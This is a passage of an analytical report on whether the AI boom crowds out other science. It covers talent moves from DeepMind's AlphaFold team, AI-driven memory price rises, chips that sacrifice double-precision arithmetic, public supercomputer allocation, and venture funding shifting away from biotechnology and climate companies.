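Jumper's case also shows how counting job changes can mislead. Earlier this year, before he left for Anthropic, Google moved him and Adler to a team working to make its AI better at writing code. If they left biology, they did so then, without changing employers. A count of resignations would leave out that move and include their later one, from one AI company to another. Revelio Labs found that about 18% of career changes into AI happen within a company, but its method would miss any where the person's job title stayed the same.

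The reassignments followed a change of strategy. For nine years, DeepMind had organised its scientists around single big problems such as protein folding. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, said it now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that assist scientists and may eventually automate part of their work. According to 爱范儿, he denied that his team had changed direction, saying it had only widened its scope. Either way, competition with OpenAI and Anthropic gives Google a strong reason to put its best people on general models. That pressure could reduce scientific research that uses AI within AI companies before it affects any university.

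Biologists outside DeepMind seem fairly calm. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that other researchers have already reproduced and extended much of the work, and that the public database and prediction server remain available. DeepMind says many of the moves happened more than a year ago. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had chosen a problem on which it could clearly show success, and had succeeded.

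Moult also listed unsolved problems, including how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. The break-up matters only if the same people would have solved those problems next, and nobody can know that. But taking scientists from a team that has largely finished its task sets research back less than taking them from most other teams.

Some well-known AI researchers are moving in the other direction. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues are founding a company called Discovery Loop, whose goals include better medicines. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, sees this as part of a wider trend but doubts that it will produce many drugs, because engineers are used to solving problems within a known framework and much of biology doesn't have one yet. If that is right, an AI expert who enters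 biology may not make up for a biologist who leaves it, even though a simple count would show no net loss.

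## Does AI leave less computing for the rest of science?

Scientists who stay in their own fields now compete with AI companies for computer parts. AI could leave other sciences with less computing by making memory and processors more expensive, by leading chipmakers to design for AI instead of simulation, and by taking up time on public supercomputers. The evidence is strong for prices, mixed for chip design, and thin for public supercomputers.

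### Why memory became expensive

A computer holds the data it is working on in memory chips, mostly DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control about 95% of the world's supply, according to The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry*. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips so that the processor can read them faster. A Micron executive estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

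Suppose a factory makes 100 million gigabytes of ordinary memory a year and then switches 30% of its capacity to HBM. It now makes 70 million gigabytes of ordinary memory and 10 million of HBM. Buyers of ordinary memory have lost 30 million gigabytes so that AI companies could gain 10 million.

AI data centres also buy the standard server memory that laboratories buy for their own servers. The market research firm TrendForce found that extra orders for this memory from North American cloud companies were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

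By late 2025, DRAM prices were 172% higher than a year earlier, according to NAND Research's *Memory & Flash Crisis* (2026). TrendForce forecast a further rise of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, then raised that to 90–95%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that global DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose by only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped therefore rose about 4.5-fold, although some of that increase may reflect a shift to more expensive types such as HBM.

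Prices are rising fast while supply barely grows, which is a sign of crowding out. Matteo Rinaldi, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the shortage is "an AI-driven memory demand shock" and more structural than the pandemic chip shortages.

AI's share of demand for memory chips is uncertain. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use 50–70% of the memory chips made this year, but data centres also run email, online shopping and banking. AI Productivity's *AI's Hunger for Memory Chips Is Forcing Scientists to Scale Back Research* quotes a TrendForce estimate that AI accounts for about 20% of DRAM production.

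### What laboratories can afford

The research computing office at the University of British Columbia, UBC ARC (2026), reported in February that hardware prices had risen by more than 50% in two months. At 50% higher prices, a grant meant to pay for 30 servers would buy 20. Delivery times had also grown from two or three weeks to as long as five months, which could push projects past their grant deadlines.

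At the university's Okanagan campus, UBCO IT's *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays* gave a lower range. It told departments to expect servers and storage to cost 20–40% more and advised them to put off upgrades that weren't urgent. Server prices rise less than memory prices because memory is only part of a server's cost. If a $20,000 server contains $4,000 of memory and the price of memory quadruples, the server costs $32,000, or 60% more.

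Laboratories that use ordinary desktop hardware also pay more. *Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab* found that Nvidia's newest consumer graphics cards and high-memory Apple desktops were selling for 30–75% above their launch prices in May 2026.

*Nature* reported in March on laboratories that had cut back their research. According to AI Productivity's summary of the report, one case was Pravallika Sree Rayanoothala, a plant pathologist at Centurion University in India. Her team reduced the number of crops in a project to forecast plant diseases, and now splits its data into smaller pieces to avoid paying for expensive cloud memory. *Nature* also described researchers from parts of Africa who spend six months at richer universities abroad to run their analyses. Those trips probably have more to do with a long-standing lack of equipment than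 with AI, since they made sense before memory prices rose.

These cases show real losses, but they don't show how common such losses are. A laboratory can often keep its old machines for another year, borrow time on a national system or rewrite its software to use less memory. Buying a third fewer new servers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce research by a third, though laboratories with little money have the fewest alternatives.

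Memory prices were still rising in late 2026, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts fourth-quarter rises of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for flash memory, which computers use for storage. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that DRAM for PCs has reached another record price, but that the price of the basic flash in memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months because customers switched to other types.

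Slower growth in memory prices won't help a laboratory whose grant assumed 2024 prices, because prices will still be rising. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through the first half of 2027, and then to rise by at most 5% a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts compound to a rise of between 8% and 31% over the year. Rojas reports that Deloitte expects no meaningful new factory capacity until 2029 or 2030.

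Small buyers may also have trouble getting memory at any price. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters, but TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing. Both forecasts could be right if manufacturers are serving large customers first and cutting supply to everyone else. According to Yicai, nearly half of all purchases now fall under long-term contracts that cap the price. A university department that buys a few servers at a time is unlikely to have such a contract.

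The memory shortage is raising costs for the cloud companies too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when the total will grow by 50%. If so, their capital spending on everything else will fall by about 9% in 2027. Some of the growth in AI spending is therefore going to higher memory prices rather than more computing.

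### Chips designed for rougher arithmetic

Even a laboratory that can afford the newest chips may find them poorly suited to its work, because they work best for arithmetic that is less precise than many simulations need.

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round off the rest. Double precision (FP64) uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps about seven.

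Suppose the water in a climate model starts at 10°C and warms by 0.0000001°C every half hour. In single precision, the next number the computer can store above 10 is about 10.000001, so each time it adds the warming, it rounds the result back to 10. After a million steps, or 57 years, the model still has the water at 10°C instead of the correct 10.1°C, which double precision would give.

The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* lists weather and climate modelling, materials simulation and turbulent airflow among the uses that need double precision, or 64 bits per number. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so AI developers use 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, which saves energy and lets a chip do more calculations at once.

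Dongarra, Reed and Gannon compare three generations of Nvidia chips in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*. The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second. Vector units apply one operation to a list of numbers, while matrix units multiply grids of numbers.

| | Hopper H200 | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision, vector units | 33.5 | 40 | 33 |
| Double precision, matrix units | 67 | 40 | 33 |
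| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |

The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200 but has slower memory. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, is therefore no faster than the H100 at double precision on its vector units, and half as fast on its matrix units. Over the same period, 16-bit speed quadrupled.

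Before that, double-precision speed improved quickly. By The Next Platform's figures, it rose 8.3-fold on Nvidia's vector units between 2012 and 2020. If the H100's successors had kept up that pace for four years, Rubin would perform about 97 trillion double-precision operations a second instead of 33 trillion. That gap is probably too high an estimate of what science lost, because improvements in chip manufacturing have slowed and the old pace might not have lasted.

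AMD's chips show that Nvidia could have made its own faster at double-precision arithmetic, which many simulations need. AMD's MI250X, released in 2021 and used in the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reaches 47.9 trillion double-precision operations a second on its vector units and 95.7 trillion on its matrix units. Its successor, the MI300X, reaches 81.7 trillion and 163.4 trillion. The Next Platform concluded in 2025 that Nvidia was designing AI chips that could do some simulation, while AMD was designing simulation chips that could do some AI.

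That contrast has since weakened. AMD also halved the double precision speed of its matrix units in the MI355X, released in 2025, which performs 78.6 trillion operations per second on both kinds of unit. But AMD has announced a separate chip, the MI430X, for supercomputers that run both simulations and AI, which suggests that demand for double precision is still high enough to support a specialised product.

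Measuring by peak speed also exaggerates the loss, because many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data. Dongarra and colleagues report that today's largest scientific machines often reach only a few per cent of their theoretical peak on realistic work.

A double-precision number takes up eight bytes, so the H200 can read 0.6 trillion of them a second and Rubin 2.75 trillion. A simulation that does five operations on each number it reads runs at 3 trillion operations a second on the H200 and almost 14 trillion on Rubin, or 4.6 times as fast, even though Rubin's arithmetic is no quicker. A simulation that does 100 operations on each number gains nothing, because it reaches the arithmetic limit of both chips, about 33 trillion operations a second.

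AI companies need fast memory because large models spend much of their time moving data. Simulations limited by how fast data moves have therefore gained from AI demand, while those limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic have gained little or lost.

### Can software make up the difference?

Nvidia's answer is emulation, in which software builds a double-precision result from many less precise operations. The company claims Rubin can reach about 200 trillion double-precision operations a second this way, six times its hardware speed.

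The principle is the same as in long multiplication. Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit numbers and you need 1,234 × 5,678. You can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and then multiply each piece of one by each piece of the other:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which stands for 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which stands for 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The total, 7,006,652, is exact. Leaving out the last product would avoid a quarter of the multiplications but make the answer about 0.04% too small. Emulation involves the same choice between speed and accuracy, with more pieces. It is worthwhile when a dozen or more low-precision operations take less time than one in double precision.

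Accuracy is harder to guarantee when large and small numbers appear together. True double precision stores a separate scale for each number, so it can record both 1,000,000 and 0.001234 accurately. Common emulation methods use one scale for a whole row or column of a matrix. If the software keeps eight digits and the largest number in the row is 1,000,000, the smallest amount it can record is 0.1, so 0.001234 becomes zero. This loss is harmless if the large number dominates the result, but it matters if large numbers cancel and leave the small ones. The software can keep more digits by using more pieces, but then it runs more slowly.

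The 200 trillion figure also applies only to multiplying matrices. Calculations of how electrons behave in a material can involve a great deal of matrix multiplication, so they may gain a lot. A weather model that updates each patch of air from its neighbours mostly does other kinds of arithmetic and waits for data, so it would gain much more from Rubin's faster memory than from emulation. Emulation helps least with simulations that do heavy arithmetic on the chip's vector units.

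Relying on low-precision units also leaves science dependent on what AI companies want next. Early emulation methods used 8-bit integer arithmetic. According to Dongarra and colleagues, Blackwell could perform 4,500 trillion of these integer operations a second, but Rubin can perform only 250 trillion. If each double precision operation takes a dozen integer ones, Rubin could emulate about 21 trillion a second, which is slower than its own double precision hardware. Nvidia's 200 trillion must come from other low-precision units, and a later design could cut those too.

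Another approach is to do most of a calculation in low precision and then correct the answer, using high precision only to check it. For example, 3x = 10 can be solved with only a rough value for one third, 0.33. The first estimate is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3. Multiplying it by 3 gives 9.9, which is 0.1 too little, so adding 0.1 × 0.33 improves the estimate to 3.333. Multiplying that by 3 gives 9.999, which is 0.001 too little, and another round of correction gives 3.33333.

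This method, iterative refinement, works the same way for millions of equations at once, where finding the rough solution is nearly all of the work. It can fail when a tiny change in the equations causes a big change in the answer. Dongarra and colleagues expect future simulations to combine such methods and use double precision only for the steps that need it. But they say that scientists lack robust software for this and that most teams have short-term funding, which makes rewriting their programs too risky. Even where the new chips work well, adapting to them takes time that scientists could have spent on research.

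### Public supercomputers

Committees decide who gets time on most national supercomputers, so simulations could lose hours to AI projects without any price rising.

Governments have made AI a priority for public supercomputers. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* describes the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to link the Department of Energy's supercomputers, experimental facilities and data in one AI platform. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers computing time for AI work. Also in 2024, the EU changed the rules of EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, so that it could buy machines mainly for AI and open them to start-ups.

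A new supercomputer can devote a larger share of its time to AI than the one it replaces and still do more simulation. Horizon, a National Science Foundation system in Texas, was planned to have ten times the performance of its predecessor, Frontera, and more than 100 times the performance for AI. If Frontera had spent all its time on simulation and Horizon spent only half, simulation would still get about five times as much computing as before. A machine designed only for simulation might have provided even more, but Congress might not have funded it.

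New programmes can also add computing instead of taking it from other projects. The National AI Research Resource uses both public supercomputers and computing that companies contribute. Suppose it allocates 100 million hours, including 40 million on public machines that were already fully booked. Other projects then lose at most 40 million hours, and the other 60 million are new.

As with research grants, computing time labelled as AI may still serve another field. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* explains that the newest synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials, can generate petabytes of data in hours, faster than older methods can analyse them. SYNAPS-I, an AI platform that serves seven Department of Energy facilities, can process data on that scale in under 15 minutes, and the computing time it uses for this still goes to materials science.

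None of these plans shows that simulation has lost hours. A good test would compare the hours each programme awarded to simulation before and after 2023, adjusted for the speed of the machines. It would also compare the hours applicants requested with the hours they received, because a field can get more computing every year even as programmes reject more of its good projects. If the success rate of simulation proposals fell most on the machines that took on the most AI work, that would be fairly strong evidence of crowding out.

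### Should science pay for its own hardware?

Dongarra and colleagues argue that science must both use the hardware developed for AI and invest in its own. Scientific laboratories used to influence chip design by buying the earliest and largest machines. They no longer can, because AI data centres are far larger than even the fastest scientific supercomputers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own AI chips, and often reserve the newest ones for their own teams and a few partners.

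Their case for adapting rests partly on history. Some scientists clung to older supercomputers in previous transitions and suffered for it. Their case for public investment is that nobody else will pay for what only science needs. They propose a national programme to produce the same scientific results as today's AI data centres with about a hundredth of the energy. They would measure progress in joules per trusted solution:

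joules per trusted solution = total energy used / number of results that pass a set test of accuracy

If ten simulations use 1,000 kilowatt-hours each and eight pass the test, each trusted result takes 1,250 kilowatt-hours. A chip that used 30% less energy per run but produced only five trusted results from ten runs would need 1,400 kilowatt-hours for each. Energy per trusted result is a better measure than peak speed for anyone choosing between double precision and a faster approximation. The hundredfold target is much more speculative. Dongarra and colleagues present it as a thought experiment and have no design that would reach it.

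The strongest reason to worry less is that AI demand pays for chips that science could never have funded. Suppose a new chip costs $1 billion to develop. If scientific laboratories bought 20,000 of them, the development cost would be $50,000 per chip. If AI companies bought 5 million, it would be $200. Scientific supercomputing centres helped start this process about fifteen years ago, when they were among the early buyers of graphics chips for heavy calculation.

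How much science gains depends on which of a chip's capabilities it uses. The biomedical paper's price ranges for May 2026 were $31,000–40,000 for an H200 and $35,000–55,000 for a B200, the newer chip. At the midpoints, memory bandwidth costs about a quarter less on the B200. Double-precision throughput costs about the same on its vector units and about twice as much on its matrix units. AI demand has therefore made computing better value for simulations limited by memory bandwidth, and worse value for those that multiply large matrices in double precision, unless emulated double precision is accurate enough for them.

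Public money would probably do the most good paying for the parts that AI companies don't want. Dongarra and colleagues suggest developing custom chiplets, small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine into a larger chip, to work with existing commercial hardware. They estimate that such prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million prototype would cost about 0.6% of the Department of Energy's annual science budget, although producing the chips in quantity would cost far more.

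## Does AI draw private money away from biotechnology and other research companies?

AI companies compete with other research companies for investors as well as chips. A young biotechnology company may spend ten years developing a drug before it sells anything, and until then it depends on investors who could put their money into AI instead. American figures show little sign that AI has reduced the total that other young companies raise. The newest biotechnology companies are raising less than they were a year ago, but there are several likely reasons besides AI.

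### Borrowing, building and imports

The Goldman Sachs economists who estimate American AI investment at about $600 billion this year see three ways it displaces other investment, according to Axios. One is through technology budgets. A company with a large new AI bill may put off buying other software, which moves money between suppliers but hardly changes GDP.

Data centres can also compete with laboratories for builders. Builders' gross margins on data centres are more than twice those on projects outside the technology industry, so they have good reason to take data centre work first. A university that wants a new laboratory may have to wait longer or pay more.

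Finally, technology companies are selling bonds on what Goldman Sachs calls an unprecedented scale to pay for AI. Other companies then have to pay lenders higher interest, which makes some of their projects no longer worthwhile. The economists estimate that the rise of 0.05 percentage points in corporate borrowing costs may have reduced other investment by $10 billion, or about $1.70 for every $100 invested in AI.

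The $10 billion covers only borrowing, so it leaves out the cancelled software and the delayed laboratory. It also captures little of the effect on young research companies, which mostly sell shares instead of borrowing. Their cost of capital is the return shareholders demand.

Even if that return rose as much as borrowing costs, the effect would be small. Suppose a drug will earn $1 billion in ten years. An investor who wants 10% a year would pay $386 million for it today, and one who wants 10.05% would pay $384 million. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate has risen by about 3.5 percentage points since 2021. If the investor's required return rose by the same amount, to 13.5%, the drug would be worth $282 million.

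The $600 billion may understate what companies spend on AI. Semafor reports that Goldman economists see companies spending about as much again on software and on reorganising their work, most of which accountants record as a cost, not an investment.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman has suggested a much larger effect on the rest of the economy. Investment in computing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth, according to Fortune (2025). He reasoned that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the AI boom, and guessed, "in very rough terms", that growth in other sectors could then have made up about half of what AI contributed.

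Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money pays for imports. Imports also limit crowding out within the United States, since a server built in Asia doesn't require American factory workers. But they move some of the competition abroad. Laboratories everywhere buy memory from the same few manufacturers, so a Canadian university pays more for it when American companies build data centres.

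Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, describes a two-speed American economy in which AI-intensive sectors grow quickly while construction, manufacturing and industries sensitive to interest rates lag. Crowding out would produce that pattern, but so would high interest rates caused by something other than AI investment.

### Venture capital outside AI

Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies, hoping that a few will become very valuable. The data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publish the standard figures on venture capital in the United States. Subtracting AI investment from the total gives the amount invested in all other companies. The table uses the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) for the years to 2025 and a later NVCA summary (2026) for this year.

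| | All US venture deals ($ billion) | AI ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 34% |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65% |
| January–September 2026 | 515.8 | 426.6 | 89.2 | 83% |

Other sources report that AI received about $220 billion of the $340 billion invested in 2025. Those figures come from PitchBook and NVCA's first count, which they later revised down, but AI's share hardly changed.

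AI's share for 2026, 82.7% before rounding, covers the year to September. Subtracting the first half's figures leaves AI with roughly 70% of the $98.4 billion invested in the third quarter. Worldwide, AI took almost two thirds of that quarter's venture funding, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The nine-month share is higher because of a few very large deals early in the year. Five deals in the first quarter were worth a total of $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA.

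Private funding outside AI fell by 60% between 2021 and 2023. That money can't have moved to AI, because AI funding also fell, by 42%. Non-AI funding has grown every year since 2023 and is on pace to reach about $119 billion in 2026. Its share of total funding has dropped from 58% to 17%, even though the amount has risen by about a quarter.

That is still a weak recovery. Companies outside AI raised $118 billion in 2019, and they now raise roughly a fifth less after inflation. They might have recovered faster without AI.

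The table does limit how much AI could have taken from other companies. If they would have returned to their 2021 record of $237 billion without the boom, they are raising $118 billion less this year because of it. AI is on course to raise about $569 billion, so even on that generous assumption, nearly four fifths of its money came from somewhere else. If other companies would only have returned to their 2022 level, the loss is about $33 billion. That is 6% of what AI raises, but nearly as much as all American life science companies raised in 2025.

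Some of the shift also comes from relabelling. PitchBook's AI category includes the payments company Stripe and the betting site Polymarket. A company that would have counted as financial technology in 2019 may count as AI today, as may a company that uses AI to design drugs. The "everything else" column therefore probably understates how much companies outside AI development are raising.

### Where AI's money came from

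Some biotechnology investors think that AI has enlarged the pool of venture capital and taken little from their field. Raleigh (*Stay Humble*, 2026) points out that the assets of life science venture funds have stayed at about $200 billion since 2022, while those of other venture funds have grown by about 20% a year. On this account, technology investors raised more money and moved what they already had into AI, but nobody took money set aside for life sciences.

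Raleigh works for Atlas Venture, which invests in biotechnology and has an interest in the field looking resilient. The figures are also less reassuring than they seem, because assets that stay at $200 billion for three years lose value to inflation. A fund's assets also include the estimated value of the companies it owns, so they can grow without new contributions from investors. PitchBook and NVCA attribute the recent growth in the value of American funds' holdings to higher valuations, especially in AI.

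Venture fundraising figures are better evidence for the same conclusion. American venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA, but venture deals in those months were worth almost five times as much. Funds can spend money they raised earlier, but much of the difference must have come from other investors, which NVCA says include hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies. Nvidia, for example, probably wouldn't have funded a malaria vaccine with the money it used to buy shares in an AI developer.

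Crowding out seems more likely one step earlier, when pension funds and university endowments decide which venture funds to invest in. In the first nine months of 2026, funds of $500 million or more made up 6% of the venture funds that finished raising money but received 78% of the total. First-time funds received about 4.5%, and their number is on track to be the lowest in a decade. If a small fund that specialises in new materials can't raise money, the companies it would have supported can't either.

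AI is only one possible reason for this. Few venture-backed companies have gone public or found buyers since 2021, so pension funds have received little money back to reinvest. An investor who is short of cash may prefer a large, familiar fund regardless of what it plans to invest in.

Valuations are one way to test whether capital has become scarce. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a series A round, usually its first large one, was valued at $83 million before the investment, compared with $44 million for other companies. At those valuations, an AI company raising $10 million would give up 11% of its shares, while a non-AI company would give up 19%.

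That gap shows that investors prefer AI companies, but it doesn't show that other companies have to accept worse terms than before. A shortage of capital should lower valuations, yet the median valuation in the life sciences rose from $30 million in 2024 to $40 million in 2025. However, the number of deals fell by 7%. Investors may have funded only the strongest companies, which would raise the median even if terms had worsened for every company.

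### Biotechnology's share and level

American life science companies, which include makers of drugs and medical devices, raised $31.3 billion in 2023 and $36.3 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook and NVCA's first count. Their share of venture funding fell from 19% to 11% between those years. Without adjusting for inflation, they raised a third more in 2025 than in 2019, but the number of deals went from 2,040 in 2019 to 2,704 in 2021 and then down to 1,827 in 2025.

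Figures for biotechnology alone look worse. S&P Global (2026) counted 237 funding rounds for American biotechnology companies in 2025, 25% fewer than in 2024. The rounds raised $13.3 billion, down 8%. Both totals were the lowest since at least 2021.

Venture capital for biotechnology companies then recovered, rising 22% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026). Wu (2026), in *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*, counted $9.1 billion raised by companies backed by 26 leading investors, the most in any first half since 2022. But 76% of that money went into rounds of $100 million or more, and most of the companies were already testing drugs.

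Young companies did not share in the recovery. Seed and series A rounds brought in $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, down 15% from a year earlier and 47% from the first half of 2021. There were fewer of these rounds than in any other first half in the past decade.

Quarterly figures from the bank J.P. Morgan don't show early biotechnology funding rounds shrinking as AI funding grew, the pattern expected if AI were draining capital from them. Fierce Biotech reported the figures in *Early-stage funding slumps toward post-pandemic low, piling more pressure on biotech startups* (2026).

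| | Seed and series A rounds | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 51 | $2.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | 60 | $3.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50 | $2.3 billion |

Early-stage biotechnology companies raised almost the same amount at the start of 2026 as two years before, although AI companies were raising venture capital about six times as fast as in 2024. Most of the fall in biotechnology funding since 2025 is because that year was unusually good. BioCentury's longer record is similar, with early-stage companies raising $3.9–4.3 billion in the first half of 2019, 2020 and 2024. Inflation has made those dollars worth less, so their funding has gradually fallen in real terms.

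British companies are a useful comparison because international investors can choose between them and American AI. Barrie (2026), in *UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*, reports that British biotechnology is heading for a record year even though total British venture investment has fallen. If AI were drawing capital out of biotechnology everywhere, British companies should be struggling too. A record total could still hide a shortage of early-stage funding, as it does in the United States.

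### Why the early rounds matter

A seed round usually pays for the first experiments on a new idea, which often comes from a university. Series A money typically funds the work up to the first tests in people. Later rounds pay for larger trials of drugs that have shown some promise. A shift from early to late rounds therefore moves money away from testing new ideas.

The effect takes years to appear in human trials. The work before those trials usually takes two and a half to four and a half years, so a company that fails to raise seed money in 2026 would otherwise have started them between about 2028 and 2031. Until then, the number of drugs in human trials may look healthy.

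Suppose 100 drugs would have entered human trials in 2030, but a shortage of early money reduces that to 85. About 60% of drugs in the first phase of trials go on to the second, according to a consultant quoted by S&P Global. At that rate, about 51 drugs would reach the second phase instead of about 60. Investors in late funding rounds can't make up the difference, because they can only choose among companies that already exist.

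In Massachusetts, the largest centre of American biotechnology, money is slowing for young companies with the "riskiest science", according to findings by the state's industry association reported in *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says* (Wu, 2026). Such companies fail more often, but they also test the ideas researchers know least about. The findings are some evidence that investors are turning away more than just the weakest proposals, which would make the loss larger.

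Maddox (2026), in *‘It’s certainly not easy’*, reports that average seed funding per Boston company whose drugs have not yet reached human trials fell by 40% in a year. Maddox also gives a more optimistic interpretation, that the market is returning to normal after too many companies raised money too easily. Even if this is right, fewer new ideas are getting funding.

### Interest rates, policy and China

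Almost any comparison with 2021 is misleading because investors often paid far too much for shares during that year's pandemic boom. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in private companies that last raised money in 2021 now sell at a 59% discount. Losses like that would have made investors more careful even without an AI boom.

The 2021 biotech boom may also explain part of the shift towards late rounds. Companies that first raised money that year and survived have had time to develop drugs and begin testing them. They need large sums for trials, so some of the money that would otherwise start new companies goes to keeping them in business.

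Higher interest rates push in the same direction, because they reduce the value of distant profits most. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 10% to 13.5% cut the value of a drug ten years from market by 27%, but it would cut the value of a drug four years from market by only 12%. Higher rates help explain why early rounds are so far below their 2021 level. They don't explain why those rounds fell again in 2026, because rates were already high in 2024 and the Federal Reserve lowered them three times in late 2025.

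Investors also need a way to sell their stakes. The market for biotechnology listings has been sluggish, according to a consultant quoted by S&P Global. By Raleigh's figures, biotechnology's share of the money companies raise by going public has been falling since 2022 and was only 4% in 2025. Large drug companies have been buying instead, agreeing to takeovers worth $40.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $28.7 billion a year earlier. But they mostly wanted companies whose drugs were in late trials, which gives investors who hope to sell to them a good reason to avoid seed rounds.

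Government policy has added risks for biotechnology companies that AI companies don't face. A consultant told S&P Global that drug-pricing reforms, pressure on the National Institutes of Health's funding and the restructuring of regulators had made biotechnology look riskier and lengthened investors' timelines. These changes came in the same years as the steepest growth in AI funding, so it isn't possible to separate their effects by timing. The British figures favour policy as an explanation, because British companies depend less on American research grants, although many hope to sell drugs in the United States.

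Competition from China could produce the same pattern. An American investor can buy the rights to a Chinese drug that has been through early trials, then set up a company to develop it. That company needs a large late round but no seed round. Kailera Therapeutics, which raised the largest American biotechnology round of 2025 ($600 million), ran the phase 2 trials of its obesity pill in China.

It is hard to say how much money has moved this way. PitchBook's *2025年三季度生物制药风险投资趋势* (2025) reports five stock market listings by drug companies in China in the third quarter of 2025 and only one in the United States. That suggests the Chinese industry is growing, but the listings don't show which American companies lost funding to it.

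### Money that AI brings in

AI also attracts money to biotechnology. Dimension, a venture firm that invests where technology and biology meet, raised an $800 million fund in July (Fidler, 2026, *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’*). Some of that money may have come from investors who wanted to profit from AI and would never have put it in an ordinary biotechnology fund. Anthropic recently bought one of Dimension's companies, so some of the scientists such funds support may end up working for AI developers.

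A consultant quoted by S&P Global estimates that biotechnology start-ups using AI raise $80–90 million on average, about twice as much as others, and at twice the valuation. Those averages must describe fairly mature companies, because the median deal for an AI drug discovery company was only $9 million in a study of 28,269 deals worldwide between 2010 and 2024 (Bazaz, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in Venture Capital Investment in AI-Driven Biopharmaceutical Startups*).

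Bazaz and colleagues counted a drug company as AI-related if it listed AI as part of its business. These companies raised about $4.1 billion in 2024, while other drug companies raised $36.2 billion. Even if all of the $4.1 billion would otherwise have gone to the other companies, they lost only about a tenth of their potential funding. The loss was probably smaller, because some of the money was new to the field and some companies use the AI label mainly for marketing.

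AI companies may still have taken a larger share of early-stage funding. In 2024, 77% of AI deals were early-stage, compared with 68% of other deals. An investor who can make only one more seed investment may well choose a company with an AI model over one with an unusual theory about kidney disease. Totals for the field would not show this kind of crowding out, because both companies would count as biotechnology.

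### Following the investors

All of this evidence compares totals, so it can't show what a particular investor would have done without the boom. A better study would follow individual investors, but none seems to have done so yet. Specialist life science funds can't easily move to AI because they have promised their backers to invest in life sciences, while general funds can. Comparing the two groups would help isolate AI's effect.

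A study could compare how much general funds and biotechnology specialists have invested in biotechnology since 2022. Interest rates and drug pricing affect both groups, so if general funds had cut their investment more sharply, AI might explain the extra cut. The study would also have to check whether other investors had funded the same companies instead, and whether specialists had found it harder to raise money because pension funds preferred AI.

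### Climate and energy companies

PitchBook and NVCA ranked 20 categories of companies by the venture money they received. Clean technology fell from eighth in 2023 to twelfth in 2025, and climate technology, which overlaps with it, fell from ninth to thirteenth. Both kept almost the same rank by number of deals. Investors were therefore still backing these companies about as often, relative to other categories, but were putting large sums into other categories.

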